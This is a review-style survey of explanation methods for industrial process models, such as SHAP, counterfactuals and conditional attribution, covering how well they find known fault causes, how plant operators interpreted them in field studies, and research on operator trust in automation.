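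ForecastCF handles forecasts of a single series and does not need a neighbour. The user sets an upper and a lower bound on the forecast for the coming hours. The method computes how a small change in each past value would affect the forecast, adjusts the values slightly to move the forecast towards the bounds, and repeats both steps until the forecast lies within them.

For the invented model with a target band of 29 to 31, a gradient search would lower a to 0.25 and leave b at 1, because the slope with respect to b is zero. Substitution from a normal neighbour would copy a = 0 and then stop, because that change returns the forecast to 30. Both answers are correct for the model, but each describes a plant state that has never occurred, in which a and b differ.

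The pulp-mill prototype avoids this by retrieving historical cases instead of altering anything. It uses a k-d tree to find the five most similar cases in which Kappa lay between 27 and 32, a fixed band around the ideal of 30. Zhang and colleagues call these cases counterfactuals but acknowledge that the prototype does not find the smallest set of changes that would give the desired result, as a counterfactual method normally would. It is closer to a reference-based explanation, which shows a similar past situation and what happened then. The states it shows certainly can occur, but the past case may differ from the present one in dozens of sensor readings, and the method does not identify which differences mattered.

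### Signals that could not occur

Kotriwala and colleagues could not say how far impossible combinations of readings distort an explanation. Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, work out how large the resulting error can be. Their score for a sensor is the average drop in a detector's anomaly score when the method replaces that sensor's curve with a normal one. In the marginal version the replacement comes from any normal period. In the conditional version it comes only from normal periods in which the other sensors looked as they do now. The gap between the two has an upper limit:

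|φ(conditional) − φ(marginal)| ≤ L · W₁

L is the maximum change in the model's output per unit of change in the sensor's curve. W₁, the Wasserstein distance, measures how much the sensor's usual behaviour differs from its behaviour given the other sensors. The error can therefore be large when the model is sensitive and the sensors depend strongly on one another, as they do in most plants.

The invented example reaches this limit exactly. Replacing a with its usual 0 lowers the forecast by 4. But in normal periods when b is 1, a is also 1, so the conditional replacement changes nothing, and both a and b score 0. This third division of the credit, after (4, 0) and (2, 2), also makes sense once the reader knows that the question is whether a sensor is out of line with the sensors it usually moves with. This is a good way to find a broken instrument, but it may be worse at finding a disturbance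 that moves a whole group of sensors in their normal proportions.

### Lags and a variable's own past

One complication with time is that a model's input covers only a limited window of past data. If a process has a time constant of two hours and the window is 50 minutes long, a valve move made just before the window starts has had only 34% of its effect by the end of the window. The data in the window show only the valve's new position, so no explanation can identify the move.

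Lengthening the window can make attributions less accurate. When Mishra and colleagues lengthened it from 5 readings to 500, the share of true causes among their method's top three sensors fell from 0.59 to 0.29. They suggest that long windows make the attribution less specific. For a blast furnace, they worked with plant experts to choose a window that matched the time that reactions and material take to pass through. Adding up a sensor's scores over the window can also hide information, because a sensor that contributes +3 early and −3 late gets a total of zero.

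The second complication is that the best predictor of a slow variable is usually the variable itself. For the first-order process described earlier, with y as the temperature's deviation from normal and u as a steady valve setting,

y(t + Δ) = e^(−Δ/τ) · y(t) + (1 − e^(−Δ/τ)) · K · u

With a time constant of two hours, a forecast one minute ahead has a coefficient of 0.992 on the present temperature and 0.008 on the valve's eventual effect. The coefficients are 0.37 and 0.63 at two hours ahead, and 0.05 and 0.95 at six hours. The ranking therefore depends on the forecast horizon, even though the process is the same. A faithful explanation of the one-minute forecast ranks the present temperature first, which is true of the model but useless to someone who wants to know why the temperature is rising.

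*Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) reports that, in water-treatment data, a network that models each variable separately often predicts a variable from its recent values, so it mainly catches abrupt changes.

### Faults that show up in the valve

Feedback control shifts the evidence of a fault from the controlled variable to the variable the controller adjusts. If cooling water arrives warmer than usual, the controller opens the cooling valve further and the reactor temperature returns to its set point. The temperature soon looks normal but the valve position does not, so a model that detects the fault has to rely on the valve position. An importance score that ranks the valve first may then make the valve look faulty even though it is working correctly.

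The standard test case for such questions is the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993. The plant has a reactor, a condenser, a compressor, a separator and a stripper, and the simulation includes 20 predefined faults. In *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to recognise the faults and explained its decisions with SHAP and integrated gradients. The methods pointed to the feed A valve when the plant lost feed A, and to the feed C valve when pressure fell in the feed C supply.

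The same three variables stood out for faults that affect the reactor: the reactor temperature, the temperature of its cooling water and the cooling valve. These faults include a step change in the temperature of the incoming cooling water, random variation in that temperature, and a sticking valve. Maintenance staff can fix a sticking valve but not the temperature of the incoming water. The explanation usefully narrows the search to one part of the plant, but telling these faults apart takes other knowledge.

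### How far the methods agree

The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks outside the process industry. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means they rank the features in the same order and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. The survey also cites a mathematical proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements together, so better software will not remove the disagreement entirely.

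On Tennessee Eastman, Gravanis and colleagues found that SHAP and integrated gradients mostly picked the same variables but differed on four faults. They averaged the scores over the first 100 samples after each fault began and published the full results for two cases. The scores below are in standard deviations from the average score of all 53 variables.

| Variable | Fault 11, integrated gradients | Fault 11, SHAP | Fault 8, integrated gradients | Fault 8, SHAP |
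|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor temperature | 4.34 | 5.74 | −0.39 | 0.93 |
| Reactor cooling valve | 5.01 | 4.00 | 1.62 | 0.85 |
| Reactor cooling water temperature | 2.11 | 0.65 | 6.37 | 1.60 |
| Compressor work | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.18 | 5.04 |
| Separator cooling water temperature | 0.23 | 0.35 | −0.24 | 2.28 |

Fault 11 is a random variation in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water, and fault 8 is a random variation in the composition of a feed. Over all 53 variables, the correlation between the two methods' scores is about 0.91 for fault 11 but only about 0.19 for fault 8. The network recognised both faults with 99% accuracy, so explanation methods can disagree even when the model is accurate.

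Gravanis and colleagues judge SHAP to be closer to the root cause of fault 8 because the variables it ranked highest deviated more from normal operation. They did not check this judgement against a known root cause, and a large deviation could equally be a downstream effect. The simulated plant has analysers that measure the composition of the reactor feed, but neither method ranked any of them in its top five variables. SHAP also gave the stripper temperature a score of −3.19, which is larger in magnitude than the score of its second-ranked variable, but a list of the highest scores omits it because it is negative.

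dos Santos, Rocha and Krohling (2025), in *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes*, used SHAP to rank 52 Tennessee Eastman variables by their overall importance for detecting faults. A neural network that used only the top ten matched the accuracy of one that used all 52, at 0.872. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faults caught and the share of normal periods recognised, rose from 0.650 to 0.711. This is a good result for anyone who wants a smaller model. It also means that the other 42 variables added little that the ten did not already carry, and overlapping information is exactly the condition under which importance scores become ambiguous.

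The same researchers then applied five causal-discovery algorithms, which are designed to infer from data which variables drive others. The variables SHAP ranked highest, such as the flow of cooling water to the condenser, were also central in the causal graphs. However, the algorithms received only the ten variables SHAP had selected. The agreement is therefore not independent confirmation, because a true cause that SHAP had dropped could not have appeared in any graph.

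### How often they find a known cause

A stricter test needs faults whose origin is known. Researchers get these by staging attacks on test plants, in which they falsify a sensor reading or an actuator command and record which one. In *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) assembled 156 such manipulations, 67 from two water-treatment and distribution systems and 89 that they simulated on Tennessee Eastman. They ranked all sensors and actuators by attribution score and recorded the relative position of the manipulated one, where 0 is the top of the list and 0.5 is the result expected from guessing.

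At the moment of detection, SHAP placed the true component on average 19% to 22% of the way down its ranking, depending on the detector. Simply ranking measurements by how far they lay from the model's prediction did better, at 14% to 19%, but still put the true component first in fewer than 40% of cases.

Timing explained much of the weakness. The models looked at windows of 50 readings. When the alarm came within the first 50 readings of an attack, the window still held normal data, and SHAP's average position was 21% to 28%. When the alarm came 50 to 99 readings after the start, the position improved to between 7% and 11%, though these figures are rough because they rest on only nine to twelve attacks per model. For later alarms, when the disturbance had spread to other parts of the process, the position worsened to about 20%. An operator would also have to estimate when the fault began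 to choose the right window.

Mishra and colleagues ran a newer comparison on one of the same water-treatment datasets, which has 51 sensors and actuators. They measured the share of manipulated components that appeared in a method's top three.

| Method | Share of true components in the top three |
|---|---|
| Random guessing (3 out of 51) | 0.059 |
| KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP | 0.055 |
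| ShaTS, a Shapley method for time series | 0.393 |
| Conditional replacement, the better of two versions | 0.537 |

KernelSHAP did no better than chance. This is hard to reconcile with Fung and colleagues, who found SHAP well above chance on data that included the same plant. The result may reflect how Mishra and colleagues set up a rival to their own method more than it reflects SHAP's performance. The gain of conditional replacement over ShaTS is more convincing because both methods take time into account and the gain held for four other detectors, though it was smaller for most of them. Even so, the best method's top three contained none of the manipulated components in 14 of the 36 attacks. Each explanation took about 22 seconds to compute, which is acceptable in a slow process but less so during an alarm flood.

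Working with the plant builder Paul Wurth, the researchers also applied the method to an operating blast furnace with more than 100 sensors. When they injected artificial faults into the data, the method consistently found the affected sensors. Process engineers confirmed that it had identified the correct group of sensors in nearly all the real anomalies they examined. The paper gives no count of those anomalies, and an engineer's approval reflects how plausible a result seems as well as whether it is accurate.

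Attacks are unusual among faults because the cause is itself one of the recorded signals, so an attribution can identify it. When no sensor measures the cause, as may happen with a worn impeller, even the best attribution can only identify the sensors that responded.

### From attribution to cause

Each method supports a definite claim, and each claim is narrower than "this sensor caused the problem".

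| Method | Valid claim | Needs separate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP with independent replacement | How much each input moved this output in the model, relative to a baseline | That the altered inputs could occur in the plant |
| SHAP with correlated replacement | How much each reading tells about the output | That the model uses the sensor at all |
| LIME | The slopes of a simple formula that imitates the model near this case | That the formula imitates the model well |
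| Integrated gradients | The model's slopes, added up between a baseline and the present readings | That the baseline is a sensible comparison |
| TFT variable and attention weights | How the model mixed sensors and time steps at one stage of its calculation | The direction and size of their effect on the forecast |
| Altered counterfactual | Changed inputs for which the model gives the desired output | That the plant can reach that state |
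| Similar past case | What the plant did on that occasion | That the same cause is at work now |

People in production tend to want more than this. In *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0* (2026), Mević and Krivić interviewed four engineers at a chip maker. A chip maker is not a process plant, but the engineers made a familiar request. They wanted to know why something had gone wrong and "where to look for errors".

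In statistical notation, a forecasting model estimates E[Y | X = x], the expected outcome Y when someone observes the reading x. An operator who is about to act needs E[Y | do(X = x)], the expected outcome when someone sets X to x. The two can differ whenever something else drives both X and Y, which is nearly always the case in a plant under feedback control. Collecting more records of the same kind does not remove the difference. The two invented plants, one where steam heats the column and one where the feed drives both sensors, would produce the same data for years. Engineers can tell them apart with a causal or physical model of the equipment, or with a step test, in which they move the steam valve slightly, wait out the lag, and check whether a follows b.

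## What did operators make of the explanations they were shown?

Operators want to know about the plant, but an importance score describes a model's calculation. Two papers from 2024 record what 14 working control room operators made of such scores, eight at a copper mining company and six at a pulp producer. Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe and evaluate the tests in *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, and Zhang and colleagues report the interviews. Researchers from ABB led the work, with co-authors from the mining company Boliden and the pulp producer Södra.

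### Four views of one forecast

A copper flotation plant mixes finely ground ore with water and chemical reagents, then blows air through the mixture. The copper minerals stick to the bubbles and rise into a froth, which the plant skims off. Operators adjust the reagents and other settings to recover as much copper as possible. The pulp operators ran a digester, which removes most of the lignin from wood chips, and tried to keep the Kappa number steady. Both processes respond slowly, and small adjustments can noticeably change efficiency and profit, so a good forecast would help with both.

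The researchers trained a separate Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) on each plant's historical data, one to forecast copper recovery and the other to forecast Kappa. Operators saw the results on a web dashboard with four views.

| View | Contents |
|---|---|
| Overview | The curve of the key variable, with the model's forecast |
| Precision intervals | How often the key variable fell within each of several ranges, as a measure of past accuracy |
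| Feature importance | A matrix of the weights that the model gave to the sensors |
| Sensor detail | Past curves of the sensors, on request, with the model's attention to each time step |

For safety, the sessions took place outside the control room, each with one operator and two facilitators. The operator went through the dashboard with a mouse and said aloud what each part seemed to show before anyone explained it. This revealed many misunderstandings that an earlier explanation would have hidden, but it also means the study captured the first impressions of people with no training on the tool. The operators then compared the explanations, took a test with a hidden forecast, answered interview questions and filled in a short questionnaire. Neither paper gives the questionnaire scores.

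### A test with a hidden forecast

One way to find out whether an explanation conveys how a model works is to hide the model's output and ask the person to predict it. Researchers call this forward simulatability. The reasoning is that someone who understands why the model produces its outputs should be able to work out the next one. A full version of the test compares two success rates:

gain = P(answer matches the model | explanation) − P(answer matches the model | no explanation)

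Brorsson and colleagues ran a simpler version without the second condition. A facilitator covered a new forecast with paper and left the explanations visible. The operator pointed to where on the paper the forecast would be and said how many units the value would rise or fall. The researchers then looked at how the operator had reached the answer. They do not report how many answers were right.

Only two of seven pulp operators and two of six flotation operators used feature importance and attention to make their prediction. All four had shown a better grasp of the explanations earlier in the session. The others based their predictions on the sensors they normally rely on at work. The rest of the two papers lists six pulp operators and eight flotation operators, so the test figures cover 13 people instead of 14 and include one extra pulp operator. Either way, fewer than a third of the operators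 used the explanations as the researchers intended. The 13 were not a random sample of operators, but if they had been, the 95% confidence interval for that share would be 9% to 61%.

Brorsson and colleagues suggest that the result arose because many of the operators knew little about AI and because the test resembled their daily work. An operator shown recent curves and a blank space for the future will predict the process, as they do on every shift, rather than the model's output. The two tasks have the same correct answer whenever the model is right.

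If Kappa is about to rise to 31 and the model forecasts 31, an operator who ignores every explanation but reads the curves well will also answer 31 and pass the test. If the model wrongly forecasts 34, the same operator will still answer 31 and fail, despite being right about the plant. Only wrong forecasts can show whether someone has understood the model, so Brorsson and colleagues recommend balancing the hidden forecasts between correct and incorrect ones.

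The explanations may also have been too weak for the task. TFT weights have no sign, so even an operator who used the matrix as intended had to open the sensor's curve and work out the direction from their own knowledge of the process. For someone who already knows which sensors matter, the matrix adds an unnecessary step, so operators who skipped it may still have understood it.

In the flotation test, all eight operators had trouble finding the information they needed. The facilitators learned only after a series of follow-up questions that the dashboard lacked sensors the operators normally use. A test score alone would have made their difficulty look like poor understanding of the explanations.

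### What the operators misread

Zhang and colleagues give no counts for the misreadings, only words such as "most" and "some". Most operators did not understand the importance matrix at first glance. Those who knew less about AI commonly took an important sensor reading to be a cause of changes in Kappa or copper recovery. This is a natural reading in a control room, where people explain a drift by finding its cause, but it is risky because an operator may then adjust a flow that only correlates with the cause. A heading such as "readings this forecast relied on" would be more accurate than "importance", but the operator would still not know the cause. Zhang and colleagues advise designers to also consider other kinds of explanation, including ones that show causal effects.

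Other operators understood the matrix but disagreed with which sensors the model prioritised. Operators also found it hard to see why a sensor had its score, even after looking through its curve and the attention weights. Experts in other fields have had the same difficulty. *XALIGN* (2026) describes a user test of a visual tool for understanding AI explanations. All the participants said that the tool made clear which features were important, but that it was harder to work out why the model had made a particular prediction. Some had a background in explainable AI, so inexperience with AI is probably not the whole reason for the difficulty.

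Pulp operators who read the matrix as a list of causes were confused to see past values of Kappa ranked as an important input to the forecast of Kappa. Such a ranking is normal for a slow variable but does not explain a rise in Kappa. A clearer design might remove the variable's own history from the ranking and show it separately as the current trend. Deleting the history altogether would make the list more plausible but less faithful, because operators could no longer see that the forecast partly extends the existing curve.

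The flotation model also used variables that exist only inside the model, such as an encoded day of the month, and the operators did not understand why these were there. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such variables can be inappropriate for people with little experience of machine learning. Hiding them would simplify the screen, but the operators raised a good question. Developers should want to know whether the date stands in for something real that follows the calendar, such as planned maintenance, or whether the model learned a coincidence in its training data.

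The precision view used quartiles to show how accurate earlier forecasts had been. At both plants, some operators mistook these ranges for the limits within which copper recovery or Kappa should stay. Bands on control room screens often mark such limits. Suppose the model forecasts a Kappa of 34 and half of its past errors were smaller than 1. A range from 33 to 35 indicates how precise the forecast is likely to be, but an operator who takes it for the permitted range would conclude that 34 is fine, although the target is 30. The facilitators corrected this misreading, yet operators in general still did not use the accuracy information, so better labels would solve only part of the problem. An average over past forecasts may be of little help to someone who wants to know whether the current forecast is right.

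The most consequential misunderstanding was that the software could make changes itself, when it could only analyse and predict. Most participants thought the model adjusted the important features to improve the results. A few thought it could act on the process directly, by changing the reagents in flotation or the H-factor (a number that combines cooking time and temperature) in the digester. The operators compared the software to the automation they already had, some of which calculates the best dose of a liquid and then applies it.

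Zhang and colleagues see two dangers in operators' belief that the forecasting software controls the process. Operators may become passive because they expect the software to correct a drift that it is only forecasting, or they may avoid giving feedback for fear of upsetting the process. Explaining individual forecasts would not correct this belief, which is about the software's role. The screen needs to show at all times whether the model advises or controls, particularly now that AI moves the valves in some plants, such as the ENEOS refinery at Kawasaki.

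Operators used the matrix only to decide which sensors to look at first, and then opened those sensors' curves. The attention weights mostly repeated what the matrix already showed. Comparing sensors was laborious because the screen could not show them all at once. Operators had to find a sensor, remember its value and scroll to the next one, whereas their own control system lets them plot several variables together.

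### The power station where importance came first

In *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues (2024) obtained almost the opposite result with a model that detects anomalies. They worked with a 900-megawatt unit at Boxberg, a coal-fired power station in Germany owned by the energy company LEAG. Their model was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own inputs. They trained it on data from normal operation, so it reproduces normal readings well and unusual readings badly.

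The size of the error serves as the anomaly score, and the errors of the individual signals serve as importance scores. If eᵢ(t) is the error in reproducing signal i at time t, the signal's share of the anomaly is

cᵢ = Σₜ eᵢ(t) / Σⱼ Σₜ eⱼ(t)

where the sums run over the time window of the anomaly and over all signals j. A ring chart on the dashboard displayed these shares. The dashboard also showed similar past anomalies, the alarms from the same period, and each signal's actual curve next to the curve that the model would expect in normal operation.

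In September 2023, the researchers presented the dashboard to LEAG operators during a training day at the company's simulator centre, then interviewed five of them for about 15 minutes each. They included control room and field operators, with experience from a few months to about 40 years. Each rated the parts of the dashboard from 0 (not helpful at all) to 4 (absolutely helpful).

All five operators gave the ring chart the highest rating, because it would help them decide where to send the field operator during troubleshooting. They also liked the comparison of actual and normal curves, because their present screens do not show a signal's configured limits and looking them up takes many steps. They valued seeing only the alarms related to the anomaly, which saved them a search. The researchers had doubted whether the alarms would add anything, since the control system already displays them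 all. The operators considered similar past anomalies helpful mainly when someone had already investigated the cause and recorded the repair in a log book.

One weakness was that the chart identified signals by standard equipment codes. Experienced control room operators read these easily, but a young field operator may not, so the researchers later added a component that decodes them.

Dix and colleagues observe that the explanations gave operators insight into the state of the process, which goes beyond the usual aim of showing how a model produces its output. The Swedish operators had also tried to use their dashboard to understand the state of the process.

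### Did the task make the difference?

Feature importance may suit fault detection but not forecasting. A fault usually has a location, and a short list of deviating signals narrows the search. The list can be rough, because the field operator can look and listen on arrival. The explanations that Gravanis and colleagues computed for a simulated chemical plant would be useful in the same way, since they pointed to the reactor even when they could not separate the faults within it. But after a forecast, the operator has to decide what to change, and a ranked list of sensors does not indicate that even roughly.

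But the two studies differed in much more than the task.

| | Flotation and digester | Power station |
|---|---|---|
| Task of the model | Forecast one key variable | Detect unusual operation |
| Meaning of a high importance score | The model gave the sensor a large weight | The signal was far from its expected value |
| Introduction | Operators described the screen before anyone explained it | Researchers presented the dashboard first |
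| Task of the operators | Interpret the screen and predict a hidden forecast | Rate how helpful each part was |

The meaning of the score could be enough to explain the contrast, regardless of the task. At Boxberg, a high score indicates that a signal is behaving abnormally, so operators are right to read it as information about the plant, although the signal may belong to a valve that is correctly compensating for a fault elsewhere. It is a mistake to read a TFT weight as information about the plant. If the power station's dashboard had shown weights from inside a network, its operators might have been just as confused as the Swedish ones.

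The difference in method also matters, because nobody at Boxberg had to say what the ring chart meant or find a fault with it, so misreadings could easily have gone unnoticed. The Swedish operators might also have rated their matrix well after a proper introduction. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that five pulp operators had tried a later prototype that again forecast Kappa. All five rated their agreement with the statement that they understood feature importance at 6 out of 7, though some still relied mainly on comparisons with the past. A facilitator had helped them, and people's ratings of their own understanding are weak evidence. Still, the result makes it unlikely that forecasting by itself makes importance scores too hard for operators to understand.

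High ratings also don't establish that the ring chart identifies the right equipment. Fung and colleagues used a similar calculation, ranking signals by their distance from a model's prediction, and the component that an attacker had manipulated came first in fewer than 40% of cases. The Boxberg dashboard ran offline on exported data, so its errors could not have sent a field operator to the wrong machine. The task probably contributed to the difference between the studies, but the calculation behind the score and the way the researchers questioned the operators explain it at least as well.

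Neither study had a comparison group that used the same model without explanations, so neither can show whether the explanations improved the operators' understanding or decisions. Testing in a quiet room probably favoured the explanations, because operators could give them more attention than on a shift with alarms sounding. But the Swedish operators had to work without their familiar trend displays, which may have made them look less capable than they are. ABB researchers took part in both studies, so independent groups have yet to repeat either result.

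### What operators asked for next

The EXPLAIN Project, which included both studies, went on to develop the flotation dashboard through three rounds. Its guidebook presents a later version with plots of sensor curves, an uncertainty band around the forecast, a list of alternative models and a past episode for comparison. Operators found the overview of sensors more useful than the list of models, though they liked being able to explore different models. Only some understood the uncertainty band, so the difficulty with accuracy remained after the redesign. Operators considered past successes helpful for handling similar situations, but the prototype drew the old curves on top of the current ones, which could be confusing. Some believed that machine learning could outperform them because it takes in more data, which could encourage overreliance. The guidebook does not give the number of participants.

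The project also found that designers distinguish the model from its explanation, while operators often do not. An operator may therefore blame a poor forecast on an explanation that described it faithfully, or reject a good forecast because the explanation was confusing. The guidebook warns that operators tend to talk about the process during evaluations, and it advises facilitators to guide them back to the evaluation's goals. This advice makes sense when a researcher has only an hour to test a screen, but the digressions may be the most informative part of the session, as when the flotation operators revealed that their usual sensors were missing.

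Recent technical work has added little evidence from operators. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (2026) presents a method for explaining model predictive control. Seven experts (four control engineers, a mathematician and two psychologists) rated its explanations at 3.43 out of 5 for clarity and 3.08 for usefulness, but none was an operator. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, observe that AI models now diagnose abnormal states well, but that there has been little discussion of how to present the results to operators.

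In *eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators*, Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues (2025) had pulp operators help design the screen. They interviewed five operators in a mill's control room, held design workshops with six, and tested the resulting mock-up with three who had not taken part before. The interviews covered an earlier explainable interface at the mill, which the paper describes as unsuccessful. In the workshops, the operators discarded whatever they thought unnecessary. They considered an overview of the sensors used by the model essential, and they preferred a forecast graph that they could change. An operator would drag a planned action, such as a new H-factor, or an outside influence, such as moist wood chips, into the graph and see how the Kappa forecast responds.

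The three operators tried the mock-up in their control room, a more realistic setting than in the earlier studies. They were generally positive. One said that "today we guess a lot" and liked the idea of testing an adjustment first.

Such a graph would help operators decide what to change, which the importance matrix could not, but it would also require much more of the model. The proposed TFT forecasts Kappa 90 minutes ahead, while Hashmati and colleagues note that adjustments to the digester typically take several hours to show their effect. In a process with a two-hour time constant and no other delay, only 53% of a change's effect would have appeared by the end of the graph.

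The predicted effect could also have the wrong direction. A higher H-factor means more cooking and therefore a lower Kappa. But if operators have usually raised the H-factor when Kappa was already climbing, the plant's records will contain many periods when both were high. A model trained on those records could learn to associate a high H-factor with a high Kappa, and operators who followed its graph would then avoid raising the H-factor when the process needed it.

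## What makes operators trust automation and keep it switched on?

When a forecast graph misleads operators, the harm may go beyond one bad adjustment, because they may stop using the tool. Psychologists and engineers studied this reaction long before control rooms used machine learning. They built simulated plants, made the automation fail on purpose, and asked people after each run how much they trusted it.

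### Faults in a simulated dairy

The best-known experiments use a milk pasteuriser, which Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt for a doctoral thesis, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. Raw milk flows from a vat through a heater. Milk between 70 and 85 °C counts as pasteurised, cooler milk returns to the vat, and hotter milk burns and is wasted. Participants set the heating by hand and can either set the pump's flow rate themselves or leave it to an automatic controller. Their score is the share of the milk that comes out pasteurised.

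Muir and Moray reported two experiments with this plant in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996). They varied whether the pump delivered exactly the flow that the participant requested, missed it by a constant amount or missed it by a random amount, and they varied the accuracy of its display in the same ways. Participants trusted the pump most when it was exact and least when its errors were random.

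In *Trust in Automation*, a review of experiments, Lee and See (2004) report that a small unpredictable fault lowered trust more than a large constant one. If a pump always delivers 10% too much, an operator can compensate by asking for 9% less, but this is impossible when the error is different each time.

Muir and Moray also found that any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even a fault that didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of the pump spread to another function of the same pump, but not to an independent component. In a real plant, one absurd forecast might therefore reduce operators' trust in the whole forecasting tool but not in the level controllers.

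The original pump experiment had only six participants, and some of its findings were not replicated. In both of Jieun Lee's replications, the pump's actual errors had no clear effect on overall trust, and only random errors in the display lowered it. If real operators react the same way, a noisy instrument could make them distrust a controller that is working well.

| | Muir and Moray | Lee's first replication | Lee's second replication |
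|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 male engineering students | 12 male students, 7 of them in engineering | 6 female and 6 male engineering students |
| Bonus payments | Yes | No | No |
| Time with the pump on automatic | 12% | 64% | 27% |
| Average score | 97% | 94% | 87% |

The three groups worked with nearly the same plant, but one used the automatic pump five times as much as another. The group that used it least had the highest score, so running the plant by hand was not necessarily a mistake. The groups also differed in pay, training, country and decade, so it is impossible to single out a cause.

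### How slowly trust returns

In 1992, Lee and Moray followed people's trust in the pasteuriser over a series of runs with faults. (This is John Lee, who later wrote the review with See.) As Lee and See summarise the results, a fault lowered trust over several runs instead of all at once, and trust took time to return after the fault had gone. The change roughly followed an exponential curve, like the temperature of a column after a valve move:

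T(t) = T∞ − (T∞ − T₀) · e^(−t/τ)

Here T₀ is trust when the recovery begins, T∞ is the level it approaches, and τ is the time constant of trust. Suppose an operator's trust falls from 80 to 50 on a 100-point scale and recovers with a time constant of four shifts. If nothing else went wrong, it would reach 69 after four shifts and 79 after twelve.

In the experiment, however, trust did not fully recover. Lee and See suggest that people who had switched to manual could no longer see how the automatic controller would have performed, so they could not learn that it had improved. Distrust can therefore sustain itself, and two people who start with slightly different levels of trust may end up with one always using the automation and the other never using it.

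This matters less for software that only gives advice. An operator who ignores a forecast can still see an hour later whether it was right, but one who switches off model predictive control (MPC) can't see what it would have done. Operators should therefore regain trust in a forecasting tool more easily, if someone still looks at it.

First impressions of automation also last. In experiments with traffic information for drivers, people who started with an unreliable system continued to trust and use it less even after it improved. Plants often introduce a model while engineers are still tuning it, which is convenient for the engineers but could leave the crew with a poor opinion of the model for a long time.

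### Trust in the machine and confidence in oneself

People can distrust a machine and still use it because they trust themselves even less. Lee and Moray's 1994 study found that people tended towards manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust was low, and towards automatic control when the reverse was true. A simple way to express this is the difference

D = T − S

where T is trust in the automation and S is confidence in one's own manual control, both on the same scale. The higher D is, the more a person should use the automation.

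*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), a thesis covering four pasteuriser experiments, reports strong support for the idea that trust and self-confidence influence how operators use automation. A statistical model based on these two factors explained between 61% and 87% of the variation in how people used the plant's three automatic controllers. The model also included each person's general bias for or against automation and the influence of earlier runs on later ones, so trust and self-confidence alone would explain less.

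Jieun Lee's second replication gives weaker support. When participants trusted the pump more than themselves, they left it on automatic 31% of the time and made 19 manual adjustments on average. When they trusted themselves more, they left it on automatic 25% of the time and made 45 adjustments. The difference in adjustments is large, but the difference in automatic control is small. In the few cases where the ratings were equal, automatic control was 18%, rather than between the other two values. Trust by itself had almost no correlation with time on automatic (r = 0.09), whereas Muir and Moray had found a high positive correlation.

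People's stated intentions were also a poor guide to what they did. After their first try, 10 of 11 participants said they would like to use the automatic pump, to score well and for convenience, but six of the 11 ran the plant manually in the main experiment.

Self-confidence can also be misplaced. Lee and See describe an experiment in which researchers based the automation on the participants' own behaviour, so that it performed exactly as well as they did. The participants still had more confidence in themselves. An operator with 20 years at the same column has better grounds for self-confidence than a student with a few hours of practice. The experiments suggest that such an operator will need more evidence than a newcomer before handing over control to the same software.

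### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See group the information on which people base their trust into three categories taken from Lee and Moray. *Performance* is what the automation does, including how reliably it achieves the operator's goals. *Process* is how it works and whether its method suits the present situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether the plant is using it as they intended.

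When software recommends a lower steam flow to a distillation column, the operator can judge its performance from earlier recommendations and what happened after them. Knowing that the software relies on a model fitted to summer data helps the operator understand its process, meaning how it produces recommendations. Its purpose is the company's reason for installing it, such as saving steam, keeping the product within specification or running the unit with fewer people.

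An explanation mainly addresses process. A feature importance chart partly shows how the software arrived at one recommendation, but not how often such recommendations have worked or what management wants from the software. Even on process, it covers only a single calculation, whereas Lee and See also ask whether the method as a whole is appropriate.

The three headings are connected because people infer one from another. Operators may conclude from good results that the method is sound, or expect good results because they understand the method. An explanation can therefore raise trust in performance that nobody has checked. It can also lower trust if it conflicts with what the operator sees, which is useful when, for example, a chart gives most weight to a sensor that everyone on the shift knows is broken.

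Muir and Moray expected trust in a machine to begin with its observed performance and grow towards faith, as trust between people often does. They found the opposite order, with faith the best predictor of trust at first. In Jieun Lee's replications, the best predictor at the start was dependability, meaning how far people can count on the machine. Muir and Moray's order was fragile because it was based on only six people. Lee and See offer a more plausible account, in which people base their trust on whatever information they have. For a new user, that may be only a description of the machine's purpose.

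More people seem to base their trust in automation on how well it performs than on understanding how it works. When Jieun Lee asked 11 participants what contributed most to their trust in the pump, seven named achieving a high score and four named understanding how the system worked. The participants were students playing a game with a visible score, which may have drawn their attention to performance. Real operators often wait hours for a result and may never know what caused it, so they might depend more on understanding the method.

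Lee and See recommend calibrated trust, which matches what the automation can do, rather than the highest possible trust. They add that trust should also be specific to the function and the moment. An operator might rightly trust a soft sensor in steady production and distrust it during a grade change. A questionnaire with a single overall rating cannot detect this difference.

### Why operators switch off predictive control

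The public figures on recent AI systems include little about how operators use them. MPC has been in control rooms much longer, and its problems are better known. But few researchers have measured those problems systematically, so much of the evidence comes from short visits and engineers' experience.

Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002), in *The MPC elucidator*, analysed the work of operators who supervise MPC. They found that the usual displays, which spread tables of numbers over several pages, were poorly suited to monitoring the controller, diagnosing problems and adjusting it, and they designed a graphical display to replace them. *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs*, citing earlier work by two of the same researchers, adds that plants seldom let commercial MPC packages run unsupervised. Operators have to check the results, which requires them to understand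 the controller and takes some of their attention.

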